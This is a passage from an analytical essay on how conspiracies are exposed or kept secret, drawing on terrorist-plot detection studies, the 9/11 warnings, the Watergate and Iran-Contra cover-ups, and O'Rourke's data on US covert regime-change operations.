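Grimes's own examples contradict his assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before 2013. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group that included a Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers without result. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI. Hagen adds that the leaks to reporters about Watergate might have achieved little without President Nixon's tape recordings.

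If only one leak in four is believed, the chance that a plot of 50 people comes to light within a year falls from 40% to about 12%. A government can also fail to act on information it has, as Portugal's did before the captains' coup. But coup plotters cannot rely on being disbelieved or ignored, because a security service may transfer or arrest an officer on a suspicion that would not convince a newspaper.

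### How long the secret has to last

Coady also objects that many conspirators need secrecy only for a while. Hagen gives the example of the campaign of misleading claims that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The public came to accept that it had been misled, but too late to make much difference. Coup plotters need secrecy only until their troops have moved.

A moon-landing hoax, one of the cases Grimes modeled, has to stay secret forever, so even a low leak rate eventually exposes it. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, 50 officers who need only three months to prepare a coup have a 12% chance of a leak. If they needed five years, they could keep the risk that low only by cutting the leak rate to about 0.05% or by limiting the secret to two or three people, fewer than Machiavelli allowed.

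## Terrorist plots exposed by accident, and those that were missed

Grimes's leak rate leaves out exposure by outsiders. Even if every member of a plot keeps quiet, a neighbour or a border guard may notice something odd. Terrorist plots give the best evidence on how often this happens, because several research groups have tallied how the authorities learned of them.

### The fire in Manila

In late 1994 Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, was in Manila preparing to blow up about a dozen airliners flying from Asia to the United States. His partner was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who later planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also meant to kill Pope John Paul II, who was about to visit the city. According to the encyclopedia article *Bojinka plot*, police discovered the plot on the night of 6 January 1995, after a chemical fire in the plotters' apartment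 drew their attention. A patrolman reported that it was nothing serious, but his commander, Aida Fariscal, was worried about the Pope's visit and went to look for herself.

Yousef had already bombed a cinema and a Philippine Airlines flight that autumn as tests, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks. These were far more conspicuous than a small fire, but they had not led police to the airliner plot.

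The discovery ended the plot, but Mohammed was already back at his government job in Qatar. One of Yousef's accomplices told the Philippine police that he and Yousef had also discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. After a 1996 air crash, a US commission on aviation security issued a report that concentrated on bombs smuggled aboard, as in the Manila plot, and did not mention suicide hijackings.

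### The arrest and the warnings of 2001

On 13 August 2001 Zacarias Moussaoui began training on a flight simulator in Minnesota. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Within days a local FBI agent concluded that he was an extremist preparing an attack, possibly a hijacking, and the immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, who was helping coordinate the September 11 plot, but the FBI did not know this.

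The agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. To get the warrant they sought, they had to show that he was working for a foreign power, a term that covers terrorist groups. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters thought this was not enough. When a headquarters agent complained that the request was alarmist, a supervisor in Minneapolis replied that he was trying to stop someone "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center". The CIA's director heard about the case on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he considered it the FBI's business. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until 11 September. Two days after the attacks, the British government received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and passed it on the same day.

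Other leads concerned two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA knew in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, and a cable in March reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but the agency did not tell the FBI. An FBI analyst working at the CIA connected these reports on 21 August 2001. A week later, a colleague asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent wanted to join the search, but the colleague told him that the rules on sharing intelligence barred criminal investigators from it. The 9/11 Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules.

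In a July memo, an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and had asked headquarters to look into it. The managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks. The Commission doubts that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thinks the FBI might have taken Moussaoui more seriously.

### Why nobody joined the warnings up

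The 9/11 Commission's report lists ten missed opportunities in its chapter "Foresight-and Hindsight". Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* counts 23, eleven at the CIA and twelve at the FBI.

The Commission's first explanation is that each agency watched its own area. The CIA looked for threats overseas, and the FBI waited for signs of a threat from people already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack targets inside the country. The Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no doctor is in charge of the patient.

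The agencies also had too many warnings to sort through. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, put the number of terrorist threat warnings in the tens of thousands or more. The reports that alarmed officials that summer rarely gave a time, place or target, and the people working on Moussaoui and Mihdhar did not connect their cases to those reports.

The Commission's most useful explanation is that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied an established method for anticipating surprise attacks to the use of aircraft as weapons. American intelligence analysts developed the method after Pearl Harbor. They imagined how an enemy might strike, listed the signs that such an attack would leave, and then looked for them. The Commission argues that if the Center had done this, analysts would soon have seen that the attackers needed a trained pilot willing to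 die, and would have listed suspicious flight school students as a sign. Moussaoui's arrest would then have been a recognizable warning even to people who had never heard of him.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, as the Commission admits. It quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that the relevant signals are easy to pick out after an event, because everyone then knows what they pointed to. The Commission also selected the ten opportunities that mattered from a great many leads that did not.

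Better use of the warnings might not have been enough either. The Commission believes that detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plan, but that keeping them out of the country probably would not have. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get in. The plot therefore had room for failure at that step, unlike Stauffenberg's.

The government had done better in December 1999. Officials were already anxious about computer failures at the turn of the millennium when Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings. Soon afterwards a US customs agent stopped Ahmed Ressam at the Canadian border with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. The FBI, which usually shared very little, passed information freely for several weeks, and worried citizens swamped its offices with calls.

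Customs officers caught Ressam without understanding his plot. They noticed a nervous driver and at first suspected drugs, but they had a routine for searching cars. The agents in Minneapolis largely understood what Moussaoui was but could not persuade headquarters. An accident or odd detail exposes a plot only if someone recognises its significance or has a routine for looking further, and can act on what they find.

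### Plots under surveillance

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) describes a plot exposed by a shop employee who wasn't sure what he had seen. In January 2006 some men took a video to a shop in New Jersey to have it copied. In the video, the employee saw them chanting and firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He went home unsure what to do, decided that it was not his job to judge whether the threat was real, and called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. In May 2007 it arrested six men for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base.

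Dahl finds the same pattern, a public tip followed by an informant, in the 2006 plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain to the United States. The Philippine Star's *First plot to blow up US airlines foiled by Manila accident* (2006) compared that plot with Yousef's, which Philippine police uncovered because of a fire. The British arrests instead followed an investigation.

Surveillance of a plot can also leak. In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi drove from Colorado to New York, where he and two others planned to attack the subway. British officials had been intercepting another suspect's emails to a contact in Pakistan, and the FBI was following Zazi because he had written to the same contact. As he reached the city, officers stopped and searched his car, telling him it was a random drug search. On the same day New York police detectives questioned an imam about the case without informing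 federal investigators. Within hours the imam warned Zazi by telephone. The FBI, which was tapping the line, heard the call and arrested Zazi and his accomplices earlier than it had intended.

### How investigators found the plots

Dahl collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Dahl counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its targets and caused no significant damage. The authorities or other outsiders stopped 128 of the plots, 15 failed during the attack, and the plotters called off nine. The cause of failure for the remaining 24 is unknown or disputed.

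*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009, nearly all of them meant to cause casualties. It counts 18 as executed, whether or not they hurt anyone, and the other 68 as foiled by the authorities. The attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 is therefore a failed plot in Dahl's data but an executed one here.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a third count, by Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson for START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots since 1993. It distinguishes plots that failed because the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds from plots that somebody else foiled, though one plot can be both. Outsiders foiled 82% of the plots at least in part.

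| How the plot came to light | Dahl: 89 plots stopped inside the US | Strom and colleagues: 68 foiled plots | START: foiled jihadist plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips | 74% | 35% | 46% |
| Surveillance, interception or known links to terrorism | 12% | 25% | 36% |
| Unrelated police work or a chance encounter | up to 16% | 18% | 4% |

The columns differ partly because Dahl counted every factor that contributed, Strom and colleagues counted only the first clue, and START counted the main cause. START also puts 13% of its cases in a separate category for on-the-spot interventions, some of which may have been lucky.

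All three studies suggest that pure accident exposes few plots. Dahl found nine chance encounters among the 128 plots that outsiders stopped, and classes the Manila fire as other police work. Strom and colleagues found six cases in which officers discovered a plot while dealing with something unrelated, such as a traffic stop. People were the most common source of clues. In twelve of the 68 foiled plots, the first clue came when a plotter approached an informant or undercover agent for help, which supports the suspicion that recruiting is the most dangerous part of a conspiracy.

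These figures probably overstate how well detection works. All three studies rely on public sources, so they miss plots that ended quietly. Some of the foiled plots might never have gone far without the informant, and START acknowledges criticism that such operations amount to entrapment. Dahl also points out that informants may have been present in attacks that succeeded, which a list of failed plots leaves out.

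### Missing information or missed meaning

In Dahl's data, most foiled plots failed because officials had precise information about what a particular group was planning, usually from a tip or an informant. He uses this finding to argue against the common view that the government usually has the information it needs and fails to "connect the dots". Strom and colleagues found only three plots in which links between separate investigations or databases triggered the full investigation. In a later book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl also disputes the idea that surprise attacks succeed because warnings get lost in the noise.

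This does not refute the Commission. A list of foiled plots shows what works in the existing system, and if agencies are bad at combining clues, few plots on the list will have been foiled by combining them. The executed plots are a better test. Strom and colleagues found that in seven of the 18, somebody had noticed a clue that could have stopped the attack. In 2009, for example, the FBI read emails between Nidal Hasan, an army officer, and a radical cleric, and decided that they were research for a paper Hasan was writing. Hasan later carried out the shootings at Fort Hood, a Texas army base.

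Including the 68 foiled plots, at least 75 of the 86 plots (87%) had produced a clue that someone saw, and the authorities stopped about nine in ten of those. That is a high rate, but clues are easier to recognize in hindsight than among incoming reports. The FBI's online tip line received more than 2.3 million tips in the decade after 2001, on crimes of all kinds. A member of the public supplied the first clue in 20 of the foiled plots. Even if all 20 clues had come through that line, they would have made up one in every 115,000 tips.

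### Larger and longer plots

In Strom and colleagues' data, nearly 30% of plots by one person reached execution, compared with 11% for small groups and 20% for large ones. Secrecy seems easier alone, as Machiavelli thought, but the chance of reaching execution does not fall steadily with group size. Large organisations such as al-Qaeda may make up for the extra risk with training and money. The number of plots is also small, so even if group size made no difference, a gap as large as the one between lone plotters and all groups would turn up about one time in seven.

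START's figures look more decisive, but its definition of a lone wolf excludes many of the plotters whom the police caught. Of the plotters START classes as lone wolves or possible lone wolves, 63% had some success, compared with about 21% of all plots. A lone wolf must have had no face-to-face contact even with people he only believed to be sympathisers, so someone who confided in an undercover officer doesn't count as one. Two-thirds of the plots involved one person, but only 14% were the work of true lone wolves.

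None of the three studies compares the length of foiled and successful plots. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, studied how long plots last and noted that the overwhelming majority of people prosecuted in terrorism cases had no link to a specific plot against the country. Longer plots should be riskier, since each month gives outsiders another chance to notice. But simply comparing the lengths of foiled and successful plots would exaggerate this effect, because the police often let a plot run while they gather evidence. In START's data, 61 of the 114 plots with enough information came to light when the plotters first told someone what they intended, and the authorities let 12 of those continue to the final stage.

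## Watergate and the cost of covering up

The Watergate break-in was discovered, like some of the terrorist plots, because someone noticed an odd detail. In the early hours of 17 June 1972 Frank Wills, a security guard at the Watergate complex in Washington, found tape over the bolt of a door that should have locked. He called the police, who arrested five men inside the offices of the Democratic National Committee. The men had broken in undetected in late May and had come back to fix a faulty listening device.

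The arrests exposed the burglary, but for nine months the people behind it managed to hide who had ordered it and paid for it while the FBI, a grand jury and the press investigated.

### Holding on until the election

One of the burglars, James McCord, was head of security for the Committee to Re-elect the President, Richard Nixon's campaign organisation. Gordon Liddy, the committee's general counsel, had planned the burglary with Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer. According to *U.S. v. Haldeman* (1976), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the convictions of Nixon's aides, John Mitchell, who had resigned as attorney general to run the campaign, approved the scheme in March 1972. The court described the events in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict, as appeals courts do, but much of its account rests on tape recordings.

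The campaign's leaders first tried to get McCord out of jail before the police learned his real name, but the new attorney general refused to help. They then issued a statement suggesting that McCord had been working for private clients. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, approved the statement although he had heard that the break-in was Liddy's operation. His assistant removed embarrassing papers from the White House files, and Mitchell's deputy, Jeb Magruder, burned others in his fireplace.

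Hunt had left a safe full of compromising material in an office next to the White House. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, suggested that the White House counsel, John Dean, destroy it. Dean refused because too many staff and Secret Service agents knew he had it. He and Ehrlichman gave the most sensitive papers to the FBI's acting director, Patrick Gray, and told him that nobody should ever see them. Senator Ervin, who led the Senate's inquiry, wrote in a personal statement in the *Final Report of the Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities* (1974) that Gray destroyed State Department documents that Hunt had been falsifying.

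The FBI was tracing the burglars' cash to campaign donors. On 23 June Nixon and Haldeman discussed whether the donors would say that the burglars had approached them directly. In the recording, published as the Miller Center's *The Smoking Gun* (2023), Haldeman objected that "we're relying on more and more people all the time". He preferred to have the CIA tell the FBI to stay out, and Nixon agreed. This delayed the FBI's interviews by about two weeks, until Gray, the FBI's acting director, asked the CIA to put its request in writing and the CIA's deputy director replied that the agency had no interest in the matter.

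The conspirators decided to blame everything on Liddy, who had promised to keep silent. They then had to explain why the campaign had given him $199,000. Magruder told the grand jury that the money was for security at the party convention and for protecting campaign speakers, and a colleague lied to support him. In September the jurors recalled Magruder to ask about two meetings in his calendar at which Liddy had presented his plans, so he needed more lies.

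Meanwhile Herbert Kalmbach, a Nixon fund-raiser, was collecting money for the defendants. His courier left $187,000 in telephone booths and airport lockers between July and mid-September. On 15 September the grand jury indicted only Hunt, Liddy and the five burglars. A Democratic House committee chairman tried twice in October to open an inquiry but could not get enough Democrats to attend. On 7 November Nixon won re-election with 61% of the vote.

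### Why the cover-up kept growing

Six days after the election Hunt telephoned Charles Colson, a White House aide, to complain that the promised money had not arrived. Colson recorded the call. Haldeman then released money from a secret fund of $350,000, and by February Fred LaRue, a friend of Mitchell's, had paid out $167,000. In March Hunt demanded another $122,000 before his sentencing, and LaRue delivered $75,000. LaRue's and Kalmbach's payments totaled $429,000, more than twice what the campaign had given Liddy.

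Dean warned Nixon on 21 March 1973 that the problem was growing because "it compounds itself". According to the Nixon Library's transcript of their meeting with Haldeman, Dean named the people who knew: the burglars' lawyers, three lawyers at the campaign committee, and some of the conspirators' wives. He expected the defendants to keep demanding money in prison and estimated the cost at a million dollars over two years. Nixon replied that he could get a million dollars in cash.

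Each step meant to hide the burglary had left something else to hide.

| Act of concealment | What it added |
|---|---|
| Removing the contents of Hunt's safe | Staff and agents who knew that Dean had taken them |
| Using the CIA to stop the FBI | Two CIA chiefs who could testify about it, and a recording of Nixon agreeing to it |
| Explaining Liddy's money | False testimony by Magruder and a colleague |
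| Paying the defendants | A fund-raiser, a courier, a lawyer, secret cash, and more obstruction of justice |

The conspirators also had an older crime to hide. In 1971 Hunt and Liddy had used some of the same burglars to break into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Hunt threatened to send Ehrlichman to prison over the break-in, and Egil Krogh, another White House aide, had already lied under oath about knowing the burglars. Because some of the same men took part in both burglaries, anyone investigating one might discover the other.

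Some invented numbers show how recruiting raises the risk of a leak. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the rough figure used earlier for coup plotters, ten people who share a secret for four years have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance of at least one leak. If they steadily recruit ten more people a year, the total rises from 40 person-years to 120, and the chance of a leak rises to about 70%. The real risk was probably higher, since people facing prison have more reason to talk than officers waiting for a coup.

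The original secret had been easier to keep than the cover-up. Before the arrests, the burglars only had to avoid notice, and nobody was looking for them. Afterwards, a grand jury could summon witnesses, who then had to refuse to answer, tell the truth or commit perjury. The courts also decided when each defendant would face trial and sentencing, so the conspirators could not set the timetable.

A cover-up of this kind also has no end date. In a conversation printed in Time's *Watergate*, Nixon said that even if the defendants got their million dollars, they would "crack" after he had left office, though he thought people would not care much by then.

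### How it came apart

On the afternoon of 21 March Dean warned that a defendant who had pleaded guilty, apparently Hunt, might offer to tell the judge everything before sentencing, according to another Nixon Library transcript. The danger came instead from McCord, who had not pleaded guilty and was not taking money. He had written to the judge, John Sirica, two days earlier. In the letter, reproduced in the Ford Library Museum's *Watergate Files*, McCord reported that the defendants had been under political pressure to plead guilty and stay silent, and that witnesses had lied at the trial. He asked to speak to Sirica in private because he did not trust the FBI or the Justice Department. He also wrote that he could get a much harsher sentence if he refused to answer the judge's questions.

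Sirica made the letter public on 23 March, and soon Magruder, Dean and LaRue were talking to prosecutors. Nixon and his remaining aides considered blaming Dean for everything and explaining the payments as help with legal fees and family expenses. Dean already feared that they were making him the scapegoat. On 30 April Nixon fired him, and Haldeman and Ehrlichman resigned.

In June Dean told the Senate committee that Nixon had taken part in the cover-up. According to Time's *The Hearings*, the White House said instead that Nixon had called the payments blackmail and scoffed at the idea of making them. It might have remained Dean's word against the president's if Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, had not told the committee on 16 July that Nixon had been recording his own conversations.

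Haldeman testified that Nixon, after saying he could raise a million dollars, had added that "it would be wrong". On the recording, Nixon says something like this many minutes later, when discussing clemency for the defendants. A jury later convicted Haldeman of perjury for that testimony.

Nixon refused to hand over the tapes. In October 1973 he ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding them, and the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order. Members of Congress introduced 22 resolutions calling for impeachment. Nixon then surrendered some of the tapes, one of which had a gap of more than eighteen minutes that experts attributed to at least five separate erasures. On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had to hand over more, and three of the justices who ruled against him were his appointees. In early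 August the White House released the conversation of 23 June 1972, and many Republicans who had defended Nixon told him to resign or face impeachment. He left office on 9 August.

The first article in the House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) accuses Nixon of obstructing the investigation but not of ordering the burglary. A grand jury had already indicted seven men and named 18 other people, including Nixon, as co-conspirators. Its charges against his aides had a similar focus. Eleven of the thirteen counts concerned false statements to investigators, and none charged anyone with planning the break-in. Kalmbach, his courier and Hunt's lawyer were among the 18, though they became involved only after the arrests. A jury convicted Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Robert Mardian, a campaign official, on 1 January 1975. Rochvarg,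 who worked on Mardian's appeal, notes in *Watergate, Multiple Conspiracies, and the White House Tapes* (2012) that an appeals court reversed Mardian's conviction.

### Do cover-ups always unravel?

The Watergate cover-up achieved the conspirators' main aim, which was to get through the 1972 election, though people often cite it as proof that cover-ups fail. Dean told Nixon that before the vote "there was no price too high to pay" to stop the affair from blowing up. The cover-up may not have been needed even to win, since Nixon's margin was so large that he might have survived the truth about the burglary. The conspirators also wanted to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, but they failed.

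Ervin thought the conspirators might have hidden the affair for good if not for Sirica, the press, the Senate committee and the special prosecutors. He was praising his own committee, but the events of autumn 1972 support him. The FBI had been investigating for months, the newspapers had linked Mitchell to a secret fund, and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, yet prosecutors had charged only seven men.

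Hagen's point that the leaks to reporters might have achieved little without the recordings is more convincing for Nixon than for his aides. By the time Butterfield revealed the taping system, McCord, Magruder, Dean and LaRue had talked, and Haldeman and Ehrlichman had lost their jobs. Prosecutors could probably have convicted some aides on testimony alone. But Nixon might have finished his term if he had never recorded himself, or had burned the tapes before anyone asked for them. Few conspirators keep such a complete record of their crimes, so Watergate probably makes cover-ups look more fragile than they are.

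In the Iran-Contra affair, officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profits to arm the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had banned military aid to them. The operation became public in 1986 through people the officials did not control. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crew member, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales.

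Oliver North, the White House staff officer who ran much of the operation, then shredded documents, and his superior, John Poindexter, destroyed an order that Reagan had signed. Investigators recovered many of their electronic messages from backup copies. But Poindexter testified that he had never told Reagan about the money for the Contras, and nobody found a document that proved otherwise. An independent counsel obtained eleven convictions, but appeals courts overturned North's and Poindexter's. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including a former defence secretary who had not yet stood trial. Reagan had served out his term, and the cover-up may have protected him even though it failed to hide the operation.

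### When success ends the need for secrecy

Coup plotters usually announce themselves on the radio as soon as they think they are winning. The Portuguese captains did not need to hide what they had done on 25 April 1974, because by the next day no police force or court could arrest them. Successful plotters can still face Machiavelli's third danger, revenge after the deed, but secrecy does little to protect them from avengers who already know whom to blame.

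Nixon's victory in 1972 left him in control of only the executive branch. That helped for a while, since Gray's FBI passed its reports to Dean and a Justice Department official kept Dean informed about the grand jury. But Nixon could not dismiss Sirica, the Senate or the Supreme Court. Firing Cox removed one investigator, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept another. McCord's letter shows why partial control was not enough. McCord distrusted the investigators who answered to the president, so he wrote to Sirica instead.

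Chile's military rulers went much further, closing Congress soon after the 1973 coup and decreeing an amnesty in 1978 that covered most of the crimes committed since then. Even so, they hid many of their killings, partly because foreign governments and some of their own supporters would have objected. Their protection also depended on staying in power. Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, and in 1998 British police arrested him in London at a Spanish judge's request. He died in 2006, still facing charges in Chile but never convicted.

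## The record of covert operations by states

Two of the men convicted over the Watergate burglary, Howard Hunt and James McCord, had spent years at the CIA. Hunt had worked on the agency's overthrow of the Guatemalan government in 1954 and its attempt to do the same in Cuba in 1961. Those operations had trained staff, large budgets and months of preparation, and the US government would not prosecute anyone for taking part. If skill and money can overcome friction, a rich state's covert operations should succeed more often than plots by captains and burglars.

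### Sixty-four campaigns

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) catalogues American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. It counts an operation as covert regime change if the United States tried to replace another state's leaders or type of regime and did not intend to acknowledge its role publicly. O'Rourke said on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she required at least three government documents for each case and had probably missed some. She found 64 covert cases, and in 25 of them (39%) the forces Washington backed came to power.

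O'Rourke also found six overt cases, including the invasions of Grenada and Panama. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply by O'Rourke, puts the success rate of overt operations at 66%, or four out of six. Six cases are too few to prove much. If the true success rate were only 39%, at least four of six operations would still succeed about 17% of the time.

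Each covert case is a whole campaign. The attempts to remove Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1968 included an invasion, assassination plots and coup attempts, but they count as a single failure. Iran in 1953 counts as a single success, although the first attempt there failed. The 39% therefore measures how often the United States succeeded after however many attempts it made, and the rate for single attempts must be lower.

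The results differ greatly by method.

| Operations | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering in elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| All covert operations | 64 | 25 | 39% |
| All overt operations | 6 | 4 | 67% |

O'Rourke's other two methods are sponsoring coups and encouraging popular revolutions. Sponsoring coups worked much better than arming rebels. Nearly half of the covert successes were interventions in elections, mostly in friendly countries such as Italy, France and Japan, where the American-backed party was often ahead in the polls anyway. Without the election cases, the covert success rate falls to 13 out of 48, or 27%.

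### Which governments fell

O'Rourke sorts the operations by motive. Offensive operations were meant to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. Preventive operations were meant to stop a state from becoming a threat later, for example by joining the Soviet side. Hegemonic operations were meant to keep weaker neighbours obedient, mostly in Latin America. Preventive and hegemonic operations replaced the government about half the time, but the first eighteen offensive operations all failed. The first to succeed was in Afghanistan, after Soviet troops left in 1989.

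If each of those eighteen had had a 39% chance of success, the odds of all eighteen failing would have been about one in 7,000. If each had a 10% chance, the success rate O'Rourke found against allies of the Soviet Union, all eighteen would fail about 15% of the time. The success rate was 43% against non-aligned states and 70% against America's own allies. Weak states and democracies were also easier targets. The CIA was the main actor in nearly all of these cases, so differences in the operator's skill can hardly explain a gap between 10% and 70%.

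One of the failed offensive operations was in Albania. From 1949 the CIA trained Albanian exiles and sent them home to start an uprising, but Soviet intelligence found out where they would land, and Albanian forces captured or killed them. Denison (2020), in *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business*, thinks the operation would have failed even without the leak, because some of the exiles had collaborated with the Italian and German occupiers and few Albanians would have followed them. The CIA also paid for radio broadcasts that began at 4 p.m., but the Albanian government didn't turn on the electricity until 6 p.m.

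The success rate did not rise with practice. The United States launched 16 of the 64 operations in the last decade of the Cold War, and six of them succeeded (38%), compared with 19 of the 48 before that (40%). The later targets may have been harder, since nine of the 16 relied on armed dissidents. But O'Rourke found little sign of learning. Presidents and the CIA commissioned several reviews, which repeatedly found that covert action rarely worked, but they continued to use it.

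### How often the secret held

In about 70% of O'Rourke's covert cases, somebody publicly accused the United States during the operation. In others the target knew but kept quiet, because it had infiltrated the operation and wanted to learn more, or because an accusation would have suggested that it faced serious resistance at home. Parties that had won elections with American money also had no reason to mention it.

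Exposure often did no decisive harm. About 19 of the 64 operations escaped a public accusation. Even if all of those succeeded, at least six of the 25 successes came despite an accusation. Who found out and what they wanted mattered more than exposure itself, as with the American intelligence officers who knew the date of the Chilean coup.

Rival powers sometimes helped keep each other's covert operations secret. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) describes research by the political scientist Austin Carson on why they do so. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew against American ones under orders to use only memorised Chinese words on the radio, which they forgot in their first real fight. American officials knew the Soviets were fighting but did not publicise it, because they feared public anger would force them into a larger war.

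A government can also hide its part in an event that everyone can see. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, point out that audiences can work out who stood to gain without a leaked document. They argue that governments therefore sometimes pair an effective covert action with a public one that achieves little, to give people another explanation for the result. Their main example is the CIA's operation in Guatemala.

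### Choosing a method that usually fails

Grauer, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, finds it puzzling that a rational government kept using a method with such a poor record. O'Rourke answers that covert operations seemed to risk little. Local allies did most of the fighting and suffered most of the retaliation, so officials thought they might as well try even when success was unlikely.

The launch rule for coups also applies to covert operations, so plotters who lose little by failing should accept poor odds. If the loss from failure is a ninth of the gain from success, and doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. The CIA's planners usually had little to lose by failing, so a low success rate does not show that they were incompetent.

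Low stakes may also have made covert operations less likely to succeed. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer, argues that a state that chooses covert means is often unwilling to commit fully, while its target is fighting to survive. He adds that planners provide too little money when they want results at little cost, and give vague orders when they want deniability. O'Rourke also attributes failures to vague orders, poor control over local allies, a habit of abandoning them, and the target's counterintelligence. The United States kept overt force for the cases it cared about most, so the gap between the 39% success rate for covert operations and the 66% rate for overt ones partly reflects how hard it tried.

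*Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025) offers some evidence that the consequences of exposure influenced these decisions. Covert interventions peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, were rarest in the mid-to-late 1970s, and rose again under President Reagan. The decline began before Congress set up formal oversight in the mid-1970s. Nedal and Schramm attribute it to growing attention from members of Congress, who could embarrass a president with a single speech.

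### Iran, August 1953

Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister of Iran, had nationalised the country's British-controlled oil industry. The CIA and British intelligence planned to have the Shah dismiss him and appoint a retired general, Fazlollah Zahedi. The Shah hesitated for weeks before he signed the decrees. Late on 15 August 1953 the commander of the Imperial Guard took the dismissal to Mosaddegh's house, but somebody had warned Mosaddegh, and loyal troops arrested the commander. The CIA's internal history, written the next year, blamed the leak on an indiscreet Iranian officer and the long delay, which had given him more time to talk.

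The Shah fled to Baghdad and then Rome, and the government announced on the radio that it had defeated a coup. On 18 August CIA headquarters told its officers in Tehran that the operation had failed and that they should do nothing more that could be traced to the United States. The next day crowds calling for the Shah's return filled the streets, and some army and police units joined them. They took the radio station, and Zahedi came out of hiding to announce that he was prime minister. Mosaddegh surrendered on 20 August, after a battle at his house that killed many people.

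The second attempt worked largely because much of the first plot was still in place. Zahedi and most of the officers on his side were still free. The Shah's decrees were genuine, so the CIA's Iranian agents could circulate copies and present Mosaddegh as having defied the law. Mosaddegh believed the danger had passed, and on 18 August he ordered the police to clear demonstrators off the streets, which kept many of his own supporters at home.

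Historians disagree about how much the CIA contributed to the success of the coup against Mosaddegh. Its agents helped to start the demonstrations, but clergy, merchants and officers had their own quarrels with him, and a British-led boycott of Iranian oil had damaged the economy. CIA headquarters had given up a day before the coup succeeded, so the outcome can't have simply resulted from its planning.

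### The Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a programme to help Castro's opponents. The plan was at first to send small groups of guerrillas into Cuba, but by the end of the year it had become a landing by an army of exiles. That November the CIA's task force judged that such a landing could not succeed unless the Defense Department took part. A Guatemalan newspaper had already reported the exiles' secret training camp, and in January 1961 The New York Times described it on its front page.

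President John Kennedy, who took office later that month, still wanted an operation he could deny. The CIA had proposed landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could retreat. Kennedy thought this too conspicuous, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where a large swamp and about eighty miles separated the exiles from the mountains. They also halved the number of aircraft in the first air strike. The cover story was that defecting Cuban pilots had flown the planes. When it collapsed within a day, Kennedy cancelled a second strike planned for the morning of the landing.

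About 1,400 exiles went ashore on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than a hundred and eventually capturing nearly 1,200. According to records declassified in 2000, the Soviet Union had learned the date of the landing more than a week ahead, and the CIA knew that it had. The agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, later called the hope of plausible denial a "pathetic illusion". Field (2026), in *Trump wants regime change in Iran*, notes that the invasion pushed Cuba closer to the Soviet Union, the opposite of what Washington wanted.

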